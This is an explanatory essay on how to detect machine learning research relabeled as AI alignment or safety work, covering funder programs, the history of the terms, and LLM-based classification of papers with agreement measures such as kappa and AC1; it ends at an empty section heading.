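# Detecting when existing machine learning work is relabeled as alignment research

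## What relabeling is and why alignment funding raises the question

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers or users intend. AI safety is a broader term, with disputed boundaries, for research on preventing harm from AI. Both began as small specialties and now attract money from governments, companies and charities. Over the same period, researchers in several older areas of machine learning have started describing more of their work as alignment or safety research. The areas most in dispute are robustness (keeping a model reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile), interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs) and fairness (keeping a model's errors from falling harder on some groups of people). In some cases the research changed along with the description, but in others only the name changed, so anyone who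 wants to know how much alignment research this money has funded needs a way to tell these cases apart.

### A robustness paper with an alignment introduction

A hypothetical researcher, Ines Marlow, published a paper in 2019 on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make an image classifier get them wrong. She limited how far an attacker could change each pixel, trained a classifier on images altered within that limit, and measured how often it still classified images correctly under attack. Her introduction was about self-driving cars that misread stop signs.

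In 2025 Marlow publishes a follow-up. The introduction starts with the danger that advanced AI systems will pursue goals nobody gave them, and it presents robustness as a precondition for trusting such systems. The rest of the paper describes a bigger classifier, a somewhat better training scheme and the same measurement as in the first paper. Between the two papers, a funder announced money for alignment research, and she applied for it.

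We can better judge whether her research changed from her experiments than from her introduction, which she could have put in front of almost any robustness experiment. Suppose she had instead taken a language model agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps, using software tools) that its developers had trained to refuse certain actions, and had searched for ordinary-looking inputs that make it carry out those actions anyway. She would still rely mostly on her old skill of finding the input that breaks the model. But she would be asking a new question, about purposeful behavior that developers had tried to rule out, and her results would bear on the worry in her introduction. The accuracy of an image classifier bears on that worry only if many further assumptions hold.

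In an awkward middle case, Marlow could test a language model with something close to her 2019 attack and report how often the output changes. She would be asking the same question with mostly the same method, on a new system and new data. Much of machine learning moved to language models in those years for reasons unrelated to safety grants, so a change of system alone is weak evidence that her research agenda changed.

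### Four combinations of framing and content

A paper's *framing* is the problem its authors name, the motivation they give and the importance they claim. Its *technical content* is the question they tested, their method and data, the systems they studied and the evidence they produced. *Relabeling* means describing work as alignment or safety research without changing its questions or methods. *Redirection* means a real change in a researcher's questions or methods, whether or not the vocabulary changes too. Since framing and content can each change or stay the same, there are four possible outcomes for Marlow.

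| | Questions and methods unchanged | Questions or methods changed |
|---|---|---|
| Framing unchanged | Continuity: she repeats the classifier experiments and still writes about stop signs | Quiet redirection: she tests agents for behavior their developers tried to prevent, and still writes about "reliability" |
| Framing changed | Relabeling: she repeats the classifier experiments and writes about alignment | Open redirection: she tests agents and writes about alignment |

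Researchers have had reasons for quiet redirection, though the category may look empty. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher and a founding research director at what is now the UK AI Security Institute, recalls in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that when the word "alignment" was new, many AI researchers thought it silly to talk about AI systems having goals of their own. Someone who took the problem seriously and wanted to get past reviewers might well have written "robustness" without mentioning alignment, and a search for alignment vocabulary would miss their work.

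The grid also simplifies real careers. A researcher can change one project in three, or keep a method and gradually apply it to different questions. Both axes are matters of degree, so any yes-or-no verdict depends on the chosen cutoff.

Relabeling can also be honest, because old work can turn out to be relevant to a problem that nobody had in mind when it began. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave an early example in an essay for Edge, where he called for research on "value alignment". One route he proposed was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone wants by watching what they do. A household robot, for instance, might see its owner make coffee in the morning and learn that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. Russell noted that the technique had close relatives in economics. If a specialist in the technique had started to mention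 value alignment after reading the essay, only the framing of their work would have changed. The new framing would have been accurate, and it would have helped alignment researchers find papers they could use.

Marlow may also have come to believe in the danger she describes and concluded, rightly or wrongly, that her existing work was her best contribution to reducing it. Her motives would then have changed, but not her experiments. That is still relabeling under the definition above, which concerns what happened to the work, not her sincerity. Safetywashing, the practice *Safetywashing* (2024) is named after, is the separate charge that someone presents work as safety progress when it is not.

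Knowing whether work was relabeled or redirected doesn't establish whether it is useful for safety. Relabeled work may still be useful, and a redirected researcher may abandon a productive line of robustness work for a fashionable alignment question that yields nothing. If the work was relabeled, the grant probably did not add a new line of research, but it may have funded more of an existing one, which could be worth paying for.

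### What funders ask applicants to write

Two recent programs show where the pressure to frame work as alignment research comes from. In early 2025, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving that November) called for proposals in technical AI safety research. According to its *Request for Proposals* (2025), it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. It listed 21 research areas in five clusters, with grants typically between $50,000 and $5 million. The first cluster was adversarial machine learning, which is Marlow's field. The listed projects concerned language models, though, and covered topics such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its developers tried to prevent) and alternatives to standard adversarial training.

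Open Philanthropy encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply, and it noted that many researchers had already switched into safety and done good work there. It also warned that it might ask applicants to explain how their proposals related to its motivations, chiefly the possibility that AI systems develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. This seems a reasonable way to run a grant program, but it makes a proposal's framing weaker evidence that the research has changed. Nearly everyone who wants the money will provide the explanation, including people who plan to continue exactly as before.

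Alignment language can be weak evidence that an applicant has redirected their research. Suppose 90% of applicants who redirect their research adopt the language, and 80% of those who don't redirect adopt it too. An observer who initially thinks redirection is 50% likely should raise that estimate to only about 53% after seeing the new language (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)). If only 10% of the unredirected applicants adopted it, the same observation would raise the estimate to 90%. The evidence weakens as the two rates get closer, and a funder who asks every applicant to connect their work to alignment brings them closer.

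The other program is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of applications. The total available rose to £27 million. AISI planned another round for the summer, but its later page *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and a similar program in 2026 was unlikely.

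Between the shortlist and the final decision, applicants worked with UK AISI staff to sharpen their execution plans, budgets and theory of change, meaning their account of how the project would lead to the hoped-for benefit. The funder therefore influenced how projects were framed, and may also have influenced their content, since an execution plan determines what people will do. Readers can't tell from the finished proposal whether its alignment language only changed how the work was described or came from a discussion that also changed the experiments.

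The funded projects are similarly mixed. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying mechanism design, the economics of rules and incentives, to the control of advanced AI. They are using old tools on a new subject, which counts as redirection under the definitions above if the questions really do change. A single grant can also contain both old and new work. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, that Silverstein had already developed with G. Bruno De Luca. They plan to find out whether a change to the model's architecture makes training faster and the results better, which any machine learning funder might support. They also plan to find out whether the optimizer's predictability lets them steer training toward aligned solutions, which looks much more like an alignment question.

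### How the word "alignment" spread

Someone could skip the experiments and count how often Marlow and her colleagues wrote "alignment" or "AI safety" each year. The count would be easy and would provide some information, but both terms changed meaning during that period.

The current use of "alignment" as a name for the problem dates from about 2014, according to two discussion threads that rely on recollections and informal research. In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the risks of smarter-than-human AI, published a research agenda titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. In the thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, someone involved recalls that Russell suggested the term to MIRI. Another participant asked Russell, who replied that he did not coin the name of the problem. The other thread, *Who else prefers AI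 alignment to AI safety*, mentions a 2002 conference paper on "value alignment" by Shapiro and Shachter that few people cited.

According to the coinage thread, MIRI's drafts of its agenda still used "Friendly AI" on October 23, 2014, but used "aligned AI" by November 20. The institute's technical program probably didn't change much in those four weeks, so one of the first uses of the new word was to relabel work that researchers were already doing. Nobody would accuse MIRI of passing off unrelated research as alignment.

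Other people also adopted the term as it spread. Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher, still preferred "AI control" in 2016 for the problem of keeping AI systems from competently pursuing the wrong thing. Sometime in the next two years he renamed his blog from *AI Control* to *AI Alignment*. According to the second thread's chronology, the term took off in 2018, when a newsletter launched in April and the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, in July. Wikipedia's editors adopted it in April 2020, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out that October. A researcher who first wrote "alignment" in 2019 could just have been adopting the term others in the field were using.

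The word "alignment" has also always covered more than superintelligence. In his Edge essay, Russell gave two reasons for studying value alignment. The first was that machines more capable than people might be dangerous. The second, which he called much more immediate, was that domestic robots and self-driving cars would need to share a good deal of the human value system. Marlow's stop signs would have fit loosely under the second.

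### How "AI safety" got broader

In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger describes a similar history for the term "AI safety". He says people worried that AI might cause human extinction adopted it around 2015, partly to make their concern respectable by grouping it with ordinary engineering problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. He thinks this partly worked. Researchers with no particular interest in extinction began to call themselves AI safety researchers, and the people who did care about extinction then popularized a narrower term, "AI existential safety", to refer specifically to their original concern.

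This is one insider's reading of other people's motives, and someone from the robustness or fairness side might give a different account. If he is roughly right, though, an author who called a robustness paper from the late 2010s "safety research" may have been accepting an invitation from the safety community, which had widened the term on purpose.

Some people have since reversed how they use the two words. In his 2021 thesis, Krueger described "AI alignment" as the more popular term and the one more specific to extinction risk. More recently, a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger notes that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. "Safety" has also become politically awkward, and some organizations now use "AI security" instead. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A researcher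 who made the same change would use safety vocabulary less often, even if their experiments stayed the same.

### Preference training and the drift of "alignment"

The largest shift came with language models. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could do many tasks but did not reliably follow instructions, because its developers had trained it only to predict the next piece of text. Developers used techniques from alignment research to turn models like it into usable products. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on people's choices.

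Krueger writes that once these methods were standard, AI researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want. He contrasts this with the older problem of getting a model to *want* to do what people want. A model can fail at the first because it lacks the skill, whatever its goals. The two problems call for different experiments, but papers on either can use "alignment" in the title.

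Textbooks and surveys now treat the newer usage of "alignment" as routine. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents preference tuning as a standard phase in building a model. It distinguishes preference alignment, which may concern little more than tone, from value alignment, which concerns viewpoint, and safety alignment, which sets hard limits to prevent harmful or catastrophic outputs. A keyword search for "alignment" does not distinguish papers about tone from those about preventing catastrophic outputs.

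Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, compared "alignment" to what political theorists call an empty signifier, a term that people can rally around because it has no fixed meaning. They collected definitions from the literature and found authors aligning AI with standards, wants, motives, intents, expectations, goals, stated preferences and idealized preferences, among others. To address this, they looked at what dataset builders ask people to judge. They sorted datasets by whether the target was broad ("which output is better?") or a named trait such as honesty, and by whether the builders imposed one detailed definition or let raters apply their own. The literature on aligning language models includes both datasets in which people chose the best summary of a text and a project that defined safety by reference to Google's AI principles, though these have little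 else in common.

That mapping is an argument with examples and doesn't measure how common each usage is. It supports the narrower point needed here, that readers learn very little from the word until they know what the annotators did, which is technical content.

Searches of titles and abstracts on arXiv, a public server for research papers, found 25 papers from 2021 that match terms for RLHF, reward models, DPO and preference optimization, 43 from 2022, 275 from 2023, 1,010 from 2024 and 1,777 from 2025. These counts are rough because they depend on which synonyms go into the search, and DPO did not exist in 2021. The early counts are probably too low, since names tend to catch on later than the work they describe. Christiano, Jan Leike and others had already published on learning from human preferences in 2017. In a separate search for safety-specific phrases, counting each paper once,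 the number of papers rose from 351 to 3,813 over the same years, about elevenfold, compared with about seventyfold for preference training. The difference is consistent with a method spreading from its original specialty into general practice, though the searches alone can't prove it.

A newly trained engineer who tunes a chatbot on customer preferences in 2025 and calls the work "alignment" has not relabeled anything. There is no earlier description to replace, and the engineer is using the ordinary word for the job. The shared vocabulary changed, which linguists would call drift. A count that treats every new "alignment" paper as either a real switch to alignment research or a false claim to be doing it will misclassify this engineer's work.

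*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that "alignment" had an older technical meaning in traditional language processing, where it referred to linking corresponding elements, such as the words of a Chinese sentence and those of its English translation. If a translation researcher published on word alignment in 2012 and works on preference training today, a yearly count of "alignment" in her papers could stay flat even though her subject changed completely. Marlow's count would jump from zero with no change of subject. To interpret either record correctly, someone has to read the sentences around the word and work out what problem the author was claiming to address and what colleagues in that subfield meant by the term that year.

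## Measuring how a paper is framed

One person can read the sentences around "alignment" in everything Marlow has written, but nobody can do that for a field that publishes tens of thousands of papers a year. Researchers who study the whole field therefore write down a rule for what counts as safety research and have assistants, crowd workers or language models apply it. The choice of rule matters because the same paper can count as safety research under one rule and ordinary machine learning under another.

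### Four rules for what counts as safety research

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) catalogs research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Riedel and Deibel wanted to help donors compare organizations by their research. They included a paper if concern about TAI directly motivated its contents and the contents added something substantive on the problem. They judged motivation counterfactually, excluding any paper that its authors would probably have written even without concerns about TAI safety.

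Riedel and Deibel didn't want to penalize authors who cared about TAI but kept it out of their papers for the sake of appearances. They also didn't want to admit everything relevant to safety, because that would let in every paper on adversarial examples, and they thought those were motivated by an interest in capabilities and near-term safety. Marlow's 2025 paper fails their criterion, since her 2019 paper is good evidence that she would have written it anyway. If she had instead tested agents and written only about "reliability", her paper would pass.

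Riedel and Deibel admit that judging motivation is subjective. The labeler also needs to know things that aren't in the paper, such as what the author was doing six years earlier. Grants make the judgment harder. If nobody worried about TAI, there would be no alignment grant, and without the grant Marlow might not have been able to afford the bigger classifier. Her paper therefore meets the criterion if it is read literally, because her funder's safety concerns caused the paper. The requirement that the concern motivate the paper's contents probably excludes it, but to apply that requirement the labeler has to separate her reasons from her funder's.

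The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a much wider rule in *What Is AI Safety?*. They count a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. A self-driving car that misreads a stop sign can hurt people, so under this rule Marlow's 2019 paper was already safety research, and her new introduction did not change its status. The rule makes it hard to relabel robustness work as *safety* research, though Marlow could still wrongly describe it as *alignment* research.

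Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field doesn't follow this rule, even though many safety researchers would endorse it if asked. They say researchers often reserve the term "safety" for catastrophes caused by future systems, or treat safety as a branch of engineering. Work on bias, misinformation and privacy fits the wide definition, yet safety researchers often treat it as marginal. The evidence is mostly quotations. For example, Wikipedia's article defines the field by harm in general but adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risk, and a widely read 2021 agenda by Dan Hendrycks and others emphasizes "long-term and long-tail risks". Such quotations show that prominent people use the narrower definition, but they can't show how common it is.

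Harding and Kirk-Giannini also describe how relabeling can work. Two teams run similar experiments on today's models, but only one presents its results as a contribution to the safety of future systems. That team needs the extra premise that future systems will resemble present ones closely enough for the lesson to carry over. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that this premise is independent of what the experiments contribute, and that the people who bother to state it are those who already think of safety as preventing future catastrophes. They regard the demand for it as gatekeeping. A donor who cares about future systems could reply that the premise is true for some experiments and false for others, so it's reasonable to want authors to state and defend it, though if stating it is enough, an author can make a paper count as safety research by adding a paragraph.

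The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology defines safety research broadly in its public statistics, as research focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal side effects in real-world conditions. This ordinarily includes work on robustness, explainability and bias. Safety has to be the paper's main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated article isn't enough. Because ETO goes by subject matter, Marlow's two papers should be classified the same way.

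Labelers can also avoid guessing at aims by checking a paper's topic against a published research agenda. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, adapted their list of 19 safety topics from two such agendas, one by Anthropic's alignment science team and the other, the Singapore Consensus, by a large international group. This makes labeling easier, but the verdict depends on who wrote the agenda and when. Hendrycks and his coauthors count robustness as safety, so Marlow's image classifier qualifies under their agenda, but a list limited to advanced systems would exclude it. When a new agenda includes a subfield for the first time, all of that subfield's existing papers can become safety research even though their text hasn't changed.

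Silva and Oduro based their overall definition of safety on the policies in which leading AI developers say what they will do if a model reaches dangerous capabilities. Most of these policies cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and loss of control over AI systems. NVIDIA and Cohere also include discrimination. Silva and Oduro know that their definition is narrower than some official ones, but they chose it because these are the risks that oblige companies to act. Marlow's classifier has nothing to do with weapons or hacking, and only her introduction connects it to loss of control.

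Here is how the four rules would treat three papers that Marlow might write:

| Rule | Classifier experiments, stop-sign introduction | Classifier experiments, alignment introduction | Agent experiments, no alignment wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors would not have written it without concern about TAI | Out | Out, if the labeler knows her earlier work | In, if the labeler can infer her motive |
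| Aims to reduce harm from AI | In | In | In |
| Topic is on a published agenda | Depends on the agenda | Same verdict, if the agenda is the same | In, on recent agendas |
| Concerns a risk in developers' policies | Out | Depends on whether the labeler trusts the introduction | Probably in |

Only the counterfactual criterion reliably separates relabeled papers from redirected ones, and a labeler needs evidence from outside the paper to apply it.

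### An early test of the counterfactual criterion

*RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) later used Riedel and Deibel's labels to test people and machines. It collected 11 classification tasks of the kind that people give to research assistants, one of which was to decide whether a paper was TAI safety research. The instructions for that task repeated the counterfactual criterion almost word for word and came with 50 labeled examples. Crowd workers who had passed a qualifying round labeled 100 papers. Five workers labeled each paper, and the most common answer was used. OpenAI's GPT-3 was given similar instructions and a selection of the same examples.

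Alex and colleagues scored the answers with a measure called F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of papers given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of papers deserving the label that get it. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 60 papers are safety research, and a labeler marks 50 papers as safety, 40 of them correctly. Precision is 40/50, or 0.80, recall is 40/60, or 0.67, and F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.73. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so nobody can get a good score by labeling everything as safety. Alex and colleagues calculated F1 once for "safety" and once for "not safety" and averaged the two scores.

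The crowd workers scored 0.609, GPT-3 scored 0.656, and GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 0.612. A program that always gave the more common answer scored 0.344, which implies that the test papers were split about 52 to 48. Coin flips would score about 0.50 on that split, so none of the three did much better than chance. The sample of 100 papers is also too small to show whether GPT-3 is better than the workers.

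The same workers did far better on another of the 11 jobs, scoring 0.857. They read the impact statements attached to papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and decided whether each one mentioned a harmful application of the research. The two scores are hard to compare because contractors had produced the reference answers for the impact statements, while for TAI the workers had to match two people who had spent months on the question and had made up the criteria themselves. Still, a difference in this direction is what one would expect if people find it easier to see what a text mentions than to work out why someone wrote it.

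These scores are out of date. The method in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) beat the crowd workers' average across all 11 tasks, 75.8% to 73.5%, though that average doesn't show how it did on the TAI papers. Today's models are far stronger, but even they can't determine from an abstract what its author would have written in a world without safety concerns. They might still score well by using shortcuts. For example, the test records included the place of publication, so a labeler could learn that Alignment Forum posts usually count as safety research. That shortcut would work on most papers but fail on the ones at issue here, where someone outside the safety community has started using its language or someone inside it has avoided doing so.

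A labeler can measure a paper's framing from what its author states in the text, without knowing the author's private motives.

### From keywords to labels

Two recent studies labeled conference papers using their titles and abstracts. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together, starting from 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Silva and Oduro, who argue that AI safety research neglects harm to Black people, used 69,290 main-track papers from 10 conferences over the same years.

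Roytburg and Miller began with a keyword screen. They read surveys of both fields and compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, which two graduate researchers then reviewed. Some of the safety keywords, such as "corrigibility" (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it) and "reward hacking", are unlikely to appear by accident, but others, such as "testing", "validation" and "honesty", could appear in almost any paper.

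They tried the lists on 225 papers that they had labeled by hand, a third of them safety, a third ethics and a third neither. The safety keywords matched 90.7% of the safety papers, but also 41.3% of the papers that weren't about safety (the false positive rate). For ethics the figures were 80% and 56%. The false positive rates on ordinary papers must have been much lower, since only 11,831 papers, about 12% of the collection, matched any keyword from either list. This may be because many of the errors in the test were ethics papers that matched safety keywords or safety papers that matched ethics keywords, as the two fields share words like "transparency".

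To remove the false positives, Roytburg and Miller gave the title and abstract of every matching paper to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, eight papers at a time. They prompted it to ignore stray keywords and classify each paper's main topic as AI safety, AI ethics or neither, with a confidence score and a one-sentence reason. This left 6,442 papers, a little over half.

Silva and Oduro had a cheap model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, read all 69,290 abstracts instead of relying on keywords, because "alignment" can refer to lining up two images and "bias" can be a purely statistical term. The model put each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability (which includes explanation methods for ordinary models) or general machine learning. They instructed it to choose ethics or safety over the other two classes in doubtful cases, because a later stage could remove papers that didn't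 belong but couldn't recover ones the screen had missed. The screen kept 8,374 papers, 3,172 of them classed as safety.

ETO built its classifier in a third way, starting with a set of articles that its staff labeled by hand. They wrote simple rules to predict those labels and kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time. They then applied the rules to a much larger set of articles and trained a classifier on the results. The clues they used included an article's year of publication, which is reasonable for a rough count but risky for studying change. If a classifier is more likely to label a paper as safety research because it came out in 2024, some of the growth it finds will be an artifact of its design. Anyone comparing Marlow's 2019 and 2025 papers should therefore hide the dates from the labeler.

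### Scoring how central the concern is

Many papers mention safety in passing, so a yes-or-no label isn't enough. Roytburg and Miller reused their keywords to score each paper. They divided the number of safety matches by the total number of safety and ethics matches, so a paper with one safety keyword and three ethics keywords scores 0.25. They called papers that scored 1 pure safety (2,874 papers), those that scored 0 pure ethics (2,959) and the remaining 609 mixed. This score makes sense for measuring the distance between two communities, but it is less useful for detecting relabeling, because a robustness paper with a single safety keyword and no ethics keywords scores 1, the same as a paper entirely about AI takeover.

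Silva and Oduro's score comes closer to measuring how a paper is framed. They used a later version of the DeepSeek model, with a prompt of about 4,100 words, to reread each of the 8,374 papers and rate how central the safety or ethics concern was (1 for a side note, 2 for a goal on a par with others, 3 for the primary goal). They then dropped the papers rated 1, which left 2,182 of the 3,172 safety papers. Over the six years, the number of remaining safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 a year, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. The sharpest change was between 2023 and 2024, when the number rose from 160 to 580.

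The labels depend partly on technical content, so this curve does not measure safety framing alone. Silva and Oduro define safety research as work on highly capable systems, which hardly existed in 2020. Under their rules, attacks on narrow image models count as reliability research and attacks on language models count as safety research. If Marlow ran her 2019 attack on a language model, her paper could move from one class to the other even if she kept her old motivation. Some of the growth therefore likely comes from the general move to language models.

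A labeler could measure framing more cleanly by recording a paper's stated purpose without regard to the system it studied. Silva and Oduro did something similar for a narrower question by having their model record, separately from the class, whether an abstract described a harm to people in the vocabulary of safety, ethics, both or neither. For papers that touched on race, the model also had to copy the phrase it was relying on before giving a label, so a person could check in a few seconds whether the label was reasonable. It would be easy to add the same requirement when labeling a paper's stated purpose.

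Abstracts may be too short to show how a paper is framed, though. Silva and Oduro report that 37% of the safety papers mentioned no harm in the abstract. If Marlow kept her abstract as dry as it was in 2019 and mentioned the danger of misaligned AI only in her introduction, neither study would detect the change.

### How well the labelers agreed

Since no official list of safety papers exists, researchers check their labels by comparing them with a second labeler's. Silva and Oduro checked DeepSeek's labels by giving samples of the papers to Google's Gemma 4 with the same prompts. For 85% of papers, the two models agreed on the subject group, such as interpretability or scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors). They also agreed for 85% of papers on whether the safety or ethics concern was central enough to keep the paper.

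The two results are much less alike than they look, because the models would have agreed far more often by luck on the question of centrality. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the share of papers on which two labelers agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label, then:

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. For the subject groups it was 0.83. There were many groups to choose from, so the models would rarely have matched by chance. Some of the agreement was guaranteed, however, because both models were told in advance whether each paper was in the safety or the ethics class. For centrality, kappa was only 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.61.

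The reason is that one answer was so common. DeepSeek passed about 77% of the papers as central enough, and the published figures imply that Gemma passed about 91%. If the two had handed out their verdicts at random at those rates, both would have passed a paper 70% of the time (0.77 × 0.91) and both would have rejected it 2% of the time (0.23 × 0.09). They would have agreed on 72% of papers without reading any of them. Kappa gives them credit only for getting from 72% to 85%, when they could have got to 100%:

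(0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.46

Kappa can be low even when labelers rarely disagree, if one label is much more common than the other. Silva and Oduro therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, AC1 estimates it as twice the average share of papers that passed times the average share that didn't, which here is about 2 × 0.84 × 0.16, or 0.27. This estimate falls as one label becomes more dominant, whereas kappa's rises. AC1 is 0.79 for these labels.

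The right measure of agreement depends on what the labels are for. AC1 is the fairer summary if the aim is to count safety papers, since the models gave the same answer most of the time. But a study of relabeling depends on the unusual cases, where a paper about something else uses safety language, and the models agreed less on those. The published figures imply that Gemma accepted well over half of the papers that DeepSeek had rejected for mentioning the concern only in passing. A study that used Gemma would have classified many more papers as having a serious safety purpose, and might have included Marlow's.

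One of the two authors then reviewed the models' disagreements by hand. On centrality, the author agreed with DeepSeek in 29 of 34 cases. This is some reason to trust DeepSeek, the stricter model on that question, though the author had helped write the definitions. On the initial screen, the author agreed with DeepSeek in only 12 of 30 cases. In the other 18, DeepSeek had kept papers that the author would have dropped, which is expected because the screening instructions were to keep papers when in doubt. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so any mistakes they share are still in the data.

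Roytburg and Miller ran a smaller check, in which two people labeled 120 of the papers that had matched a keyword. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, based on 111 examples. But 111 divided by 120 is 0.925, so the figure looks like the raw agreement rate, uncorrected for chance. If each person accepted roughly half of the papers, the real kappa would be about 0.85, which is still high. The language model agreed with one labeler on 109 papers and with the other on 113.

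### The same papers under two definitions

High agreement within a study shows that labelers can apply its definition consistently. It doesn't show that another team would have picked the same definition, and in this case we can see what happens when another team doesn't. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers in their own collection by matching titles, conferences and years. On ethics the studies mostly agreed, with 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers landing in Silva and Oduro's ethics class. On safety they didn't. Roytburg and Miller had called 1,882 of the shared papers safety research, and Silva and Oduro's initial screen distributed them like this:

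| Silva and Oduro's class | Share of the 1,882 papers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 27.3% | 514 |
| Reliability | 31.0% | 583 |
| General machine learning | 32.1% | 604 |
| Ethics | 9.6% | 181 |

Both teams gave their models the same abstracts, and the results differed mainly because the teams defined safety differently. Roytburg and Miller told their model that safety includes making advanced AI systems robust and reliable, in line with the older agendas, whereas Silva and Oduro set up a separate class for reliability so that it wouldn't count as safety. The table therefore doesn't support adding the reliability and general machine learning papers together and concluding that 63% of "safety" research is really something else.

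Definitions of robustness can't account for all of the gap. If Silva and Oduro had counted every reliability paper as safety, the two studies would still have agreed on only 58% of the 1,882 papers. Silva and Oduro say the general machine learning papers use safety vocabulary in another sense. In "conservative" reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns to avoid choices that its data barely cover. That seems plausible for many of the papers, but the studies also used different models and prompts, and with 604 papers in the group, some are probably errors by one study or the other.

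Another reason not to count these papers as relabeled is that relabeling is done by authors, and here Roytburg and Miller's model classified the papers as safety research. Some of the authors may never have used the word "safety". The 514 papers that both studies put under safety could still include relabeled work, because two labelers who take an author's introduction at face value will agree about a relabeled paper and both be wrong about what changed.

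The 583 reliability papers would still be a sensible place to start, since reliability is close enough to safety that researchers may be tempted to use the label, even though others could dispute it. Roytburg and Miller link to their code and filtered data in the version they published in 2026, so anyone can draw up a similar list. The next step would be to read the introductions, pick out the authors who present their work as safety or alignment research, and look up how they described similar experiments a few years earlier.

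## Measuring what a paper does

Looking up an author's earlier papers only helps if readers can judge whether the experiments in them are similar to those in the new paper. Readers can judge this more safely before reading the introductions, because authors describe their experiments in terms of their purpose.

### Coding the experiments

The most direct measure is for a person or a language model to read each paper and fill in a form, which social scientists call coding. The form has one line for each part of the technical content. The coder gets the sections on methods, experiments and results, but not the title, abstract, introduction, conclusion, date or authors' names. For Marlow the completed forms might look like this:

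| | 2019 paper | 2025 paper | Agent experiments she might have run instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How often does a classifier stay correct when an attacker changes pixels within a limit? | Same | Do ordinary-looking inputs get an agent to do things its developers trained it to refuse? |
| Method | Train on altered images | Same, with a somewhat better training scheme | Search for inputs that get past the training |
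| Data | Labeled images | Labeled images | Tasks with several steps and software tools |
| System studied | Image classifier | Bigger image classifier | Language model agent |
| Evidence | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of forbidden tasks the agent completes |

Coders should phrase the question so that the paper's results could answer it. "Can we trust advanced AI?" doesn't qualify, because no number in Marlow's tables would settle it.

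Language models can now fill in forms like this for whole fields. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 104,482 papers from 22 conferences and used a DeepSeek model to extract each paper's problem, methods, model architecture, datasets and performance measures, among other things. *GRAFT* (Da Silva, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to read the full text of 11,359 papers on language processing and list their problems, methods, results and contributions, with about four items under each. Three people then rated 200 of the items from 1 to 5 on how well the paper supported them. They gave 96.5% a 4 or 5, and their agreement on a shared set of 40 items was 0.91 by Gwet's AC1.

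That is good evidence that the model didn't make things up, but an item can be fully supported by the paper and still reflect only how the paper is framed. If Marlow's introduction says that her paper addresses the danger of misaligned AI, a model that lists this under "problems" is accurate. A study of relabeling would have to remove the introduction before extraction, or have the model copy the sentence that supports each item and then discard the items whose sentence comes from the introduction.

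Xue and colleagues found that their model hallucinated and couldn't assign topic labels consistently, so they sorted papers into more than 300 topics by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also makes them depend again on how a paper is framed. Rewriting the abstract could be enough to move Marlow's paper to a safety topic.

Some authors explain their question only in the introduction, so when it is hidden the coder will have to write "can't tell". One remedy is to have another coder read the whole paper. Where the two coders' forms differ, the introduction has either supplied missing information or changed the verdict, and a person can check which.

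### Comparing datasets and references

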